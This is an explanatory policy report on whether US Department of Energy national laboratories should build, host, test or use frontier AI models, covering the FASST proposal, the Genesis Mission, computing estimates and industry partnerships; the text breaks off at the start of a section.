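# Should US Department of Energy national laboratories lead or securely host frontier AI development?

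## The national laboratories and four roles they could play in frontier AI

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, which do research on subjects from particle physics to nuclear weapons. Since 2023, officials, laboratory leaders and members of Congress have proposed giving these laboratories a larger role in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build those models today. Under some plans, the laboratories would train such models themselves. Under others, they would secure companies' models, test them for dangers, or use them in research. The dispute is over which of these roles, if any, the laboratories should take on. The choice matters because whoever builds a model decides what it learns to do and who may have it, and anyone who holds a copy can run it but also risks having it stolen.

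### What the laboratories are

The government set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge during the Second World War to develop the atomic bomb. It wanted to keep fissionable material under its own control, but much of the expertise it needed was in universities and industrial firms. According to a Department of Energy (DOE) overview of its sites, it therefore used a flexible contract under which the government owns the laboratory and an outside organisation operates it. DOE still manages 16 of its 17 national laboratories this way. The laboratory directors' council lists Princeton University as the operator of the plasma physics laboratory at Princeton, and a company called Triad National Security as the operator of Los Alamos (NLDC (2021)). The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government operates itself.

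The other sixteen are legally federally funded research and development centres. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo 2026), a background report for Congress, explains the rules that come with this status. Because contractors employ the staff, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply. Contracts last up to five years, and DOE may renew them after a review; the Pacific Northwest laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. The centres exist for work that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors can do as effectively, and they may not use their privileged access to data and equipment to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. These rules do not plainly forbid a laboratory from training a large AI model. But a laboratory that proposed to train one like those already on sale would have to explain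 what need companies do not meet, and it is not clear that a wish for public ownership would count.

The laboratories also differ a good deal. Ten belong to DOE's Office of Science. They take on research that, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*, does not suit universities or firms because of its scope, equipment or mix of disciplines. Much of their equipment, including supercomputers, X-ray sources and accelerators, is for outside scientists, who apply for time on it. Three more laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) come under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Gaudioso, 2024), a Sandia employee's testimony to Congress, describes the laboratory's primary mission as keeping the nuclear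 arsenal safe, secure and reliable. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. The remaining four laboratories answer to other DOE offices.

The difference matters for AI because a plan to share models widely among scientists fits an open laboratory, while a plan to protect a model from foreign spies needs the guarded sites and classified networks of the weapons laboratories. The division is not absolute. Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, used its supercomputer Venado for materials science and disease research before moving it to a classified network in 2025.

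Congress funds the laboratories year by year, in two steps. It first authorises a programme, which sets what the programme may do and how much it may spend. It must then appropriate the money, and it can appropriate less than it authorised or nothing at all. At a hearing in February 2025, Randy Weber, who chairs the energy subcommittee of the House science committee, complained that Congress had yet to appropriate what it authorised for basic research in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *From Transformative Science to Technological Breakthroughs*, 2025). By his count, two other large spending laws had put close to $100 billion into new programmes, and only $2 billion of that went to the Office of Science and its laboratories.

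AI plans also depend on funding from Congress. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, describes a bill, which it lists as defunct, for a central DOE programme at $2.4 billion a year for five years. A laboratory that hires a team or orders a computer for several years is therefore relying on votes that Congress has not yet taken.

### Training a model, running it and copying it

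RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on protecting AI models from theft, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. This standard rises as models improve, so OpenAI's o3, which was a frontier model when Los Alamos installed it in 2025, no longer is one.

A model of this kind consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer gives the model a huge amount of text and code, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Later stages use experts' worked examples and automatically scored tasks to teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. After training, the weights stay fixed, and running the model means using them to compute an answer to a question.

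Training a model takes far more computing than using it to answer a question. Venado runs an OpenAI model for researchers at three laboratories, but training an advanced model on it would probably take years. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill that would have DOE test AI models, counts a model as advanced if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips (NNSA, 2025). Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision common in AI, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ for the whole machine. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 450 days. Training runs seldom reach even half of a chip's rated speed, so two and a half years or more is a better guess.

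This imbalance is why a copy of the weights is worth so much. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that the weights are the product of all the costly ingredients of training, and cited an estimate of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Someone who copies the weights gets the result without paying for those ingredients. The copy can also fit on one portable drive. Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee, has 400 billion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each.

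Someone with a copy of a model's weights still needs chips to run it, but far fewer than training took, and no longer needs the developer. A company that sells access over the internet can watch for abuse and close accounts, but it cannot do this for a copy on somebody else's machine. If the company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the copy keeps that training, but the new holder can remove it with further training. RAND therefore warns that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse the model.

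### Build, host, test, use

A laboratory *builds* a frontier model if its staff choose the training data and method, direct the training run, and have the weights at the end. Adapting a model that someone else trained is useful but a much smaller undertaking, and it does not count as building a frontier model. Neither does training a model for science that is not intended to match the best general models. DOE is already doing something like this with Genesis-Science-1, its first open-weight model for research, which anyone will be able to download. The Department of Energy (2026) describes it as a joint development with Arcee.

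A laboratory *hosts* frontier AI if the weights, or the computers that hold them, are on a site it controls. The laboratory may run a company's model on its own machine, or a company may build its own data centre on Department of Energy (DOE) land. *What is Super Intelligence?*, DOE's general page on AI, mentions plans for the second arrangement. DOE would then be something like a landlord, and the nearby laboratory might never handle the weights.

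*Testing* a model means measuring what it can do and what harm it could cause. DOE's page lists work on testing whether models could help someone create chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats or launch cyberattacks on the power grid. Testers can query a model through the company's ordinary service without a copy of the weights, though having one makes some tests more thorough.

A laboratory *uses* a model when it applies the model to its own work. The model can run on the laboratory's computers or remain on the company's.

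Los Alamos shows that a laboratory can host and use a model without building it. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. By August 2025, Venado was running o3 for work such as studying how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). But the laboratory may have no say over the model's successor, because OpenAI decides what to train next, when to release it and whether to offer it to the government. If OpenAI stopped offering new models, Los Alamos could keep running the old one, but that model would fall behind the frontier.

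An argument for one role may therefore not support another. The weapons laboratories have long experience of guarding secrets, which supports letting them host model weights but not the claim that they could train a better model than OpenAI. Their knowledge of nuclear weapons is relevant to testing, since a tester has to recognise a dangerous answer. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to decades of archived scientific data and to the laboratories' ability to generate more by simulation. That is a good argument for training models of physics or materials, but a weaker one for training a general model, which also has to write software and read contracts.

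Some roles may conflict. Gallo notes that federal rules require the contractor-run laboratories to work objectively and be free of organisational conflicts of interest. A laboratory that trained its own frontier model and also judged the safety of competing ones would have trouble meeting that standard. DOE could avoid this by giving the two jobs to different laboratories.

### What it would mean to lead

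People who say that DOE or its laboratories should "lead" in AI may mean that the laboratories should build the best models, that DOE should direct a national programme, or that DOE should regulate AI companies.

The word "lead" can shift between these meanings within a few lines. Gaudioso told Congress that under FASST (Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology), the laboratories would "lead R&D" on "tuned and adapted AI models", and in the next sentence that they would train, test and validate "frontier foundation models". DOE proposed FASST in 2024, but Congress never funded it. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Training a new one at the frontier costs far more than tuning one that a company has already made, and a listener could have expected the laboratories to do either.

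The Department of Energy (DOE) leads the Genesis Mission, the AI-for-science programme that President Trump created in November 2025, in the sense of directing it. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the Secretary of Energy is to combine the laboratories, their computers and their data into one research system. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade. DOE could achieve that without training a frontier model. Its own fact sheet on the team that develops models for the programme describes the work as building on industry's advances in AI.

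The Senate bill would make DOE a regulator. Developers of advanced models would have to take part in its testing programme and hand over their weights on request, and could not deploy a model unless they did. The bill gives these powers to the Secretary of Energy and does not mention the national laboratories. The laboratories would be the natural place for much of the testing, but DOE could lead as a regulator and have the testing done elsewhere.

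Comparisons to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, can mislead because they refer to two different proposals. AFP's *Trump launches 'Genesis Mission' to speed AI-driven research* (2025) reported that the order behind Genesis compares the programme's scope with that of the Manhattan Project. Other people have called for a Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

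The other label is "super intelligence". In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", though the change leaves existing legal definitions alone for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). AI companies typically use the term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), but DOE's page now applies it to any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the programme's first year. These are projects in AI for science, and the announcement's title is no evidence that DOE has set out to build a superhuman intellect.

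With the words sorted out, the main proposals fall under the four roles as follows.

| Proposal | What DOE or the laboratories would do | Role |
|---|---|---|
| FASST | Train, adapt and test AI models for science and national security | Build, test, use |
| Genesis Mission | Join laboratories, computers and data into one AI platform for research | Use; build, for scientific models |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Test companies' advanced models as a condition of deployment | Test; host, where DOE asks for the weights |
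| OpenAI's models at Los Alamos | Run a company's model on a classified government computer | Host, use |
| A Manhattan Project for AGI | Take part in a government-backed drive to create AGI | Build, host, depending on the version |

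## Whether the laboratories could build frontier models

Building is the most expensive of the four roles, and the one laboratory leaders have argued for in the most detail. Much of the argument comes from Rick Stevens, who heads computing research at Argonne National Laboratory and helped design FASST. He made the case to the Senate in September 2023, before FASST had a name, and to DOE's advisory committee on scientific computing in May 2024.

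### The argument for a government model

In his 2024 slides, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, Stevens argues that DOE's missions need the most powerful scientific tools available, and that AI is becoming one. He says companies working alone will not meet the department's needs in science and national security. He adds that a government that regulates AI needs experts who are independent of the industry, and that DOE could supply them as a neutral party. He also argues that DOE is the agency best placed to lead because it has the computers, the data and the largest scientific workforce.

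The case for DOE building its own models depends mostly on the claim that companies won't sell what it needs, because otherwise DOE could simply buy it. Stevens (2023), in *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, raised this objection, asking why researchers should not just use GPT-4. He thought they should use commercial systems as much as possible. But he said DOE had thousands of times more scientific data than the largest models had trained on, and he expected that companies would never train deeply on it. He added that scientists needed models whose training data they knew, and that security work needed the most powerful models inside guarded facilities. He said the effort would have to match the Manhattan Project in scale and investment. By 2024 he was blunter, saying of the companies that "they're interested in it; they can't afford to do it", according to AIP's *'AI for Science' Initiative at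 DOE Gains Traction* (2024).

DOE officials made similar arguments to Congress. David Turk, then deputy secretary, testified alongside Stevens on 7 September 2023. Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* reports that he pointed to DOE's existing computers and to how it could help probe AI models for dangers. A second hearing, on 12 September 2024, is recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025). Helena Fu, who directed DOE's office for emerging technologies, said at that hearing that the country needed models that "deeply understand science, math, physics, and chemistry". Senator Joe Manchin, the committee's chairman, argued that fields such as nuclear security and genomics still lacked an established commercial market.

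Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory made a weaker claim than Stevens. In *Testimony of Dr. Shaun Gleason* (2024), he credited the laboratories with scientific expertise, experimental facilities and classified data, and industry with fast development of AI hardware and software. He concluded that the two needed a tight partnership. A company could still train the model under such an arrangement.

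### What DOE planned and what became of it

Stevens's targets for fiscal 2026 were for the laboratories to train three domain-specific foundation models and have 20 AI exaflops of computing. (An AI exaflop is a billion billion operations a second at the low precision that AI uses.) The targets then rose each year through fiscal 2030, to 6, 8, 10 and 12 models and to 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 exaflops. The programme would need about 2,000 more staff. Over five years the laboratories would turn DOE's data into 1,000 trillion tokens, the word fragments on which language models train. Stevens put GPT-4's training data at about 15 trillion tokens.

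He called these frontier models, but most would have specialized in one field, such as materials, biology or the power grid, and would not have competed with the best general models. The closest to a general model would have read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and coordinated the others. So even if Congress had fully funded FASST, DOE might have ended up with a dozen good scientific models but no frontier model.

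Manchin and Senator Lisa Murkowski wrote FASST into the Department of Energy AI Act, which AGORA dates to July 2024. The bill's $2.4 billion a year totals $12 billion. It would have required DOE to set up at least eight AI centres at the laboratories, hire and train at least 500 researchers, and develop "best-in-class" foundation models within three years. The bill died, and the Genesis Mission replaced FASST, starting with $5 billion according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026).

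### The computing arithmetic

How advanced a model the plan could have produced depends on how many operations its computers could perform in one training run. If a run takes 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and the chips average 40% of their rated speed, a 20-exaflop system would perform 20 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. A 1,000-exaflop system would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷.

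Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The first-year FASST computers would have performed a seventh as many operations, and the 2030 computers seven times as many.

| Computers or training run | AI exaflops | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-7B, Argonne's own model | – | 8 × 10²² |
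| FASST, fiscal 2026 | 20 | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | – | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Solstice and Equinox, at 8-bit precision | about 550 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |
| FASST, fiscal 2030 | 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Solstice and Equinox, as advertised | 2,200 | 7.6 × 10²⁷ |

*The rows for computers assume one run of 100 days at 40% of rated speed.*

The 2030 figure overstates the computing available to each model, because it gives every chip to a single model. Stevens wanted to train about a dozen models a year, and an intermediate target in his slides divides the computing equally between training models and running them. If the same split held in 2030, 500 exaflops would be left for training. Over a year at 40% of rated speed, that is about 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations, or 5 × 10²⁶ for each of 12 models, which is roughly what Grok 4 used in 2025.

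Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate held for five more years, the largest training run in 2030 would take about 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations, some 450 times what the whole FASST system could do in 100 days. The rate may well not last, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips. But even if the largest run only doubled each year, it would reach 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations, nearly five times what FASST could do in 100 days.

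The laboratories have since announced computers on a scale that Stevens expected only around 2030. Through a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, Argonne National Laboratory is to get Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. Nvidia expects 2,200 exaflops from the two together, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*, which gives the first half of 2026 as Equinox's delivery date and no date for Solstice. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* rightly warns that the exaflops figure needs interpretation. It equals 20 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, which a Blackwell reaches only with 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros. Developers usually train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and at 8 bits the chips run at about a quarter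 of that speed.

Even then, Solstice and Equinox could perform almost four times Grok 4's training computation in 100 days, so computing power alone would not rule out a laboratory model near the 2025 frontier. But DOE would have to reserve both machines for it and turn other researchers away. Stevens raised the same problem with FASST, telling the advisory committee that its models could "completely consume" the Office of Science's two exascale supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. Oak Ridge has since added Lux, which Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, describes as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. Los Alamos is to get two more machines, Mission and Vision, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

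A company needs computing to run experiments, generate training data and serve customers, as well as for its final training run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that OpenAI's computing drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Stevens's target for 2030 was 1,000 exaflops on 0.1 gigawatts. DOE's largest planned AI system, Solstice and Equinox, would draw roughly 0.2 gigawatts, about as much as OpenAI drew at the end of 2023. This assumes 1.8 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server.

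### Whether companies leave a gap

Recent results have weakened the claim that companies would not do the work for science. In 2024 Turk imagined a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". In October 2026 *TheoPhysEval*, by Chandra and colleagues, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. A month later OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins, work that researchers usually give to specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so there is a case for DOE to train some of its own. But these results do not suggest that the main model has to come from a DOE laboratory.

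Stevens's point about cost has weakened too. Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, about 400 times what the DOE AI Act would have authorised. Companies can now afford to train on scientific data if they expect a return, but they may not expect one from a narrow problem whose only customer is the government.

The best reply is that much of DOE's work is very unlike the well-defined problems in *TheoPhysEval*. It involves detector readings, logs from half-finished simulations and classified measurements of ageing weapons materials, which a company cannot train on unless it has permission to see them.

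DOE could use this data without training a frontier model from scratch. It can install a company's model on a secure machine, as Los Alamos has done, and let the model consult the data there. If the company agrees, laboratory staff can also train the model further on that data. DOE would need to build its own model only if training on the data from the start produced a much better model than introducing it later. Stevens gave no evidence of this in 2023 or 2024, though it would strengthen his case more than any other result.

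The data also need a lot of work before training. In the talk *AuroraGPT*, Argonne computer scientist Thakur (2025) explains that language models need text, so the team has to turn raw records into written descriptions. Converting a database directly into text produces so much repetition that the model memorises it. Training a trillion-parameter model on all 1,000 trillion tokens would also take the entire 2030 system almost six months. By Stevens's rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter, which comes to 6 × 10²⁷ operations for this model.

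DOE has left the training of Genesis-Science-1 to a company, Arcee AI. Arcee's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) explains that the company will secure the computing and train the model, while laboratory scientists supply material, define tasks and check results. The weights will be open, which partly addresses Stevens's concern about trust even though no laboratory will run the training.

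His argument from independence is sound, because regulators who know only what companies tell them are in a weak position. Stevens told the Senate in 2023 that more than 1,000 language models were in circulation in the United States, too many to check by hand, and that DOE would need supercomputers and other AI systems to assess them. But these points support testing frontier models rather than building them. Testers may well learn things from training a model that they would miss by only questioning one, such as how a training run goes wrong or how the choice of data changes the result, but they can learn most of this on a model thousands of times cheaper than a frontier model.

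DOE is probably better placed than any other government agency to build frontier models, but the relevant comparison is with companies like OpenAI and Google, and DOE could still be far behind them.

### Staff, money and pace

Stevens estimated that developing and evaluating each foundation model would take about 100 people. A year earlier, he had told the Senate that world-leading groups had around 1,000 researchers and developers working on a small number of models. A hundred people may be enough for a model of materials or particle physics, but by his account they are too few for a leading general model. DOE could have put all 2,000 people on one project, but it would have had to give up the other eleven.

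Pay would be a serious obstacle. The laboratories are freer than federal agencies to set salaries, but they cannot offer shares in a fast-growing company, and Congress still has to supply the money. If each of the 2,000 staff cost $400,000 a year with overheads, the total would be $800 million a year, a third of the bill's budget. At $1 million each, which is well below what AI companies pay their most sought-after researchers, staff would cost $2 billion, leaving $400 million for everything else.

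The same money would also have to pay for computers. Reaching 1,000 exaflops at 8-bit precision would take about 200,000 Blackwell chips. If each cost $40,000, including its share of the server, the total would be $8 billion, and five years of staff at the lower figure would use up the remaining $4 billion. Later chips would be cheaper for the same speed, and DOE would not hire everyone in the first year. The plan was therefore not absurd, but it left little for electricity, buildings or the tenth of the money that the bill reserved for education and training.

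Security rules would shrink the pool of researchers the laboratories could hire. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures told the September 2024 hearing that 59% of top AI researchers work in the United States but only about 20% earned their undergraduate degrees there. At the same hearing, Senator John Barrasso called for much tighter protection against Chinese spying at the laboratories. Both concerns are reasonable, but a laboratory that admits only people who can get a clearance excludes many of the people it would need to catch up.

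If the computing used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a computer that DOE orders to match today's largest run will be 25 times too small when it arrives two years later. Companies face delays too, but they can raise money when they see a need, while DOE must wait for the next budget. DOE could rent computing in the meantime. In its *Comments of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2024), SIIA supported FASST but told DOE that reaching the planned scale would be "impossible" without commercial computing. SIIA's members include companies that would gain from such contracts, but the growth rate supports the same conclusion. SIIA also complained that DOE's usual way of buying cloud services leaves laboratories with systems that do not work together, which would be a problem for a training team, which would have to move data between them.

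AuroraGPT, a project that Stevens leads at Argonne, is the closest the laboratories have come to a trial of model-building. It aims to produce a series of increasingly large scientific models, ranging from 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, according to *AuroraGPT*, a case study from Argonne's computing facility (ALCF). By May 2025 the team had trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, according to an ALCF presentation (2025). By the six-operations rule, that took about 8 × 10²² operations, roughly a six-thousandth of the number used to train Grok 4. FASST's first-year computers could have completed that training in about three hours.

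The team learned how to train models on Aurora, whose Intel chips most AI software is not designed for. It adapted the design of Meta's Llama 3 to the machine, found and fixed instabilities, and cut one preparatory step from about an hour to two minutes. It also built tools for extracting text from scientific papers and removing duplicates. A laboratory would need these skills for any larger project.

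AuroraGPT has been less important as a source of models for working scientists. Thakur lists about 30 models on Argonne's internal service in September 2025. Four were versions of AuroraGPT, and most of the others came from companies, including OpenAI, Meta and China's Alibaba. In February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems.

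Treating this as a test of FASST would be unfair, because Argonne paid for AuroraGPT from its internal research funds and ALCF calls it a pilot project. With billions of dollars, the same people might have done far better. Gleason told the Senate that Oak Ridge worked with AMD and Microsoft on software that can train a trillion-parameter model on Frontier. But that software is a long way from a finished model that scientists would choose over a company's, and no laboratory has yet shown that it can produce one.

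### The National AI Research Resource

Congress could also spend the money on wider access to computing. The National Science Foundation leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and students computing, data and models they could not afford themselves. A federal task force estimated in January 2023 that the NAIRR would need $2.6 billion over six years, not much more than FASST would have received in one year. Members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023 to make the NAIRR permanent.

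DOE already takes part in the NAIRR pilot. Fu told the September 2024 hearing that the department had extended the life of Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer for the pilot and opened some of its experimental AI hardware to the pilot's users. Gleason added that laboratory experts help those users make good use of Summit.

At that hearing, Manchin worried that NSF was duplicating DOE's work and pressed Fu on whether the two were competing. She called their roles "very, very complementary". She said NSF trains people and funds research across the country, while DOE assembles large teams for problems that need them. On that view, NAIRR is a poor substitute for a frontier model because it divides its computing among thousands of projects, which leaves little for one enormous run. A single giant model would also do little for a graduate student who wants to test a new training method.

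AI competes with other science programmes for DOE money. DOE requested $455 million for AI in fiscal 2025, less than a fifth of what the DOE AI Act would have authorised each year. Other science programmes would have been an obvious source of money for an increase on that scale. The Genesis Mission has already raised this fear. Zhang writes that Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs it, has had to rebut reports that his office is diverting research funds.

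### The case for leaving frontier training to companies

Even if laboratory scientists could train a frontier model, sceptics can argue that a company will probably train a better one sooner, with investors' money, and that DOE can then use it. A laboratory model would cost billions, and if it came out a year late, scientists would have little reason to choose it. That money could instead pay for things that companies are unlikely to provide, such as cleaned-up experimental data, automated laboratories, and tests of whether a model's physics is right. These would remain useful as companies released better models.

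This case depends on companies continuing to sell to the government on terms it can accept. A company could withdraw, raise its prices, or refuse to let the laboratories adapt its weights for weapons work. DOE can reduce that risk by buying from several suppliers and keeping copies of good open-weight models, and a team like AuroraGPT's would preserve some of DOE's ability to train its own models. These measures cost far less than trying to stay at the frontier, but they would leave DOE with weaker models if every leading company refused to supply it. Some people also want the government to build frontier models for security, an argument that does not depend on the laboratories doing better science with them.

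## The Genesis Mission and the laboratories' partnership with AI companies

Under the Genesis Mission, DOE provides data, computers and scientific problems, and companies provide most of the general-purpose AI. This is close to what sceptics of a government-built model prefer. President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025 and DOE's actions under it in the first year are the best guide to what the government now wants from the laboratories.

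### What the order requires

*Executive Order 14363* (2025) divides leadership of the Genesis Mission between two officials. The Secretary of Energy runs the programme within DOE and may appoint a senior political official to oversee it day to day, a role Darío Gil now holds. The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) has since called the programme "led by the White House", while DOE's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) describes DOE as leading it. The order gives the laboratories' directors no leadership role.

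The order requires the Secretary to set up a research system called the American Science and Security Platform. Its computing resources include the laboratories' supercomputers and secure commercial cloud services. Its data may be public, proprietary or generated by simulation. The platform must also have robotic equipment that can run experiments directed by an AI system.

The order calls for "domain-specific foundation models" in the sciences the programme covers, and for AI agents, which are programs that carry out work in many steps, such as choosing a design, evaluating the experiment and trying again. It does not direct DOE to build a general frontier model, and it never mentions AGI. The clause on computing calls for machines capable of "large-scale model training", which someone who wants DOE to build a frontier model could cite, but a large model of materials or proteins also needs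 such machines, and the other items listed with it are for science. The order does not forbid a frontier model, so a future Secretary could propose one without asking the President to rewrite the order.

Most of the duties come with a deadline.

| Time from the order | Date | What the Secretary of Energy must do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national challenges in science and technology |
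| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing available, including from industry |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic, AI-directed experiments |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 1 year | 24 November 2026 | Report to the President on progress |

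The order requires the Secretary only to "seek" the demonstration, and the entire order is subject to available appropriations. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that an executive order cannot itself provide new funding or legal authority, so the programme depends on Congress, other agencies and companies for both.

### The first year, and how much of the money is new

DOE announced its first awards, worth $320 million, about two weeks after the order. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that most of the money went to national laboratories. Argonne received $30 million for a consortium to build self-improving AI models for several scientific fields. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will host models and data for outside researchers. DOE could move this fast partly because, as Zhang found, it had opened some of the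 competitions in 2024, before Trump took office.

In February 2026 DOE published the Genesis Mission's first 26 challenges. In March it offered research teams $293 million and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) describes the 278 winning projects named in July. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. By October there were 297 projects, and by the mission's first anniversary DOE counted 33 challenges and 20 participating federal agencies.

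The projects match the order's emphasis on science. In October, the Department of Energy announced 12 large awards. One project will create a simulated copy of a fusion machine so that its operators can test settings in advance. Another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models for biology, and a third, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, will develop AI that designs and runs particle accelerators. The awards total $159 million. The average award, about $13 million, is a sixth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4, so it would not be enough to build a frontier model.

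Winning teams also get access to the platform, which DOE unveiled during the year. The platform gives them computing time at the laboratories and tools for creating agents. DOE says its advanced AI models come "through industry partners", so a physicist with a Genesis award will often use a company's model on a government system.

It is harder to tell how much of the money is new. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington) found that most of the money in the two rounds of DOE funding came from the department's regular budget, including money the laboratories may spend on research they choose themselves. Some came from the large tax and spending law of July 2025, passed four months before the order, which gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI and the NNSA $115 million. Even if all $265 million went into the two rounds, it would cover less than half of their $613 million.

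The $5 billion often cited for the programme comes from a July White House announcement of "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" from over 15 agencies. The announcement counted research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, but gave no breakdown and did not separate new money from existing budgets. UIDP's *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026) rightly puts the word "commitments" in quotation marks, because DOE's whole Office of Science has about $8.4 billion this year and Congress has passed no appropriation for Genesis anywhere near $5 billion. Much of the sum is therefore probably already budgeted work that agencies have now directed towards the programme's challenges. This does not give the laboratories $5 billion to spend, though it may still be useful, since agencies that share data and computers can do more with the same money.

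### What the companies give and what they get

The order directed DOE to seek partners with advanced AI, data or computing, and to draw up standard agreements for working with them. By IFP's count, at least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, have signed memoranda of understanding with the department. These are usually statements of intent rather than contracts. In February 2026 DOE created the Genesis Mission Consortium. By July the consortium had 41 industry, nonprofit and philanthropic members, alongside all 17 laboratories and five NNSA plants and sites, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Gil put the number of participating organisations at about 70 in November.

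Pledges from the Genesis Mission's partners have grown faster than the membership, from $800 million in July to $2.4 billion in October. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, attributes the October total to 11 partners. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, so the other eight pledged $700 million combined. Those eight include Anthropic and Google, but Wilkinson gives no separate sum for either. The total had reached $2.5 billion by November, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

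Most of this is pledged in kind, including computing time, model access and tokens (the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models). DOE's July list also included some direct funding. Companies set the prices of their own tokens and computing, so OpenAI's $200 million pledge will probably cost it much less than that. The two chipmakers account for more than 60% of the October total, and both supply chips for DOE's supercomputers. They benefit commercially if their contributions lead scientists to write software for their chips.

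IFP reports that, in return, members can expect access to DOE's data, expertise and infrastructure. They can also join funded projects. DOE required applicants for the large awards to include a private-sector partner, and 157 companies took part in the first 278 projects, more than the number of universities or laboratories. For a developer such as Anthropic or Google, the main attraction may be working with scientists who can identify exactly where a model's answer fails, since such feedback is scarce and helps train the next model.

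In the commitments that DOE and Wilkinson describe, the companies offer their existing models, and no laboratory would be in charge of training a frontier model.

### Whether DOE has become a customer

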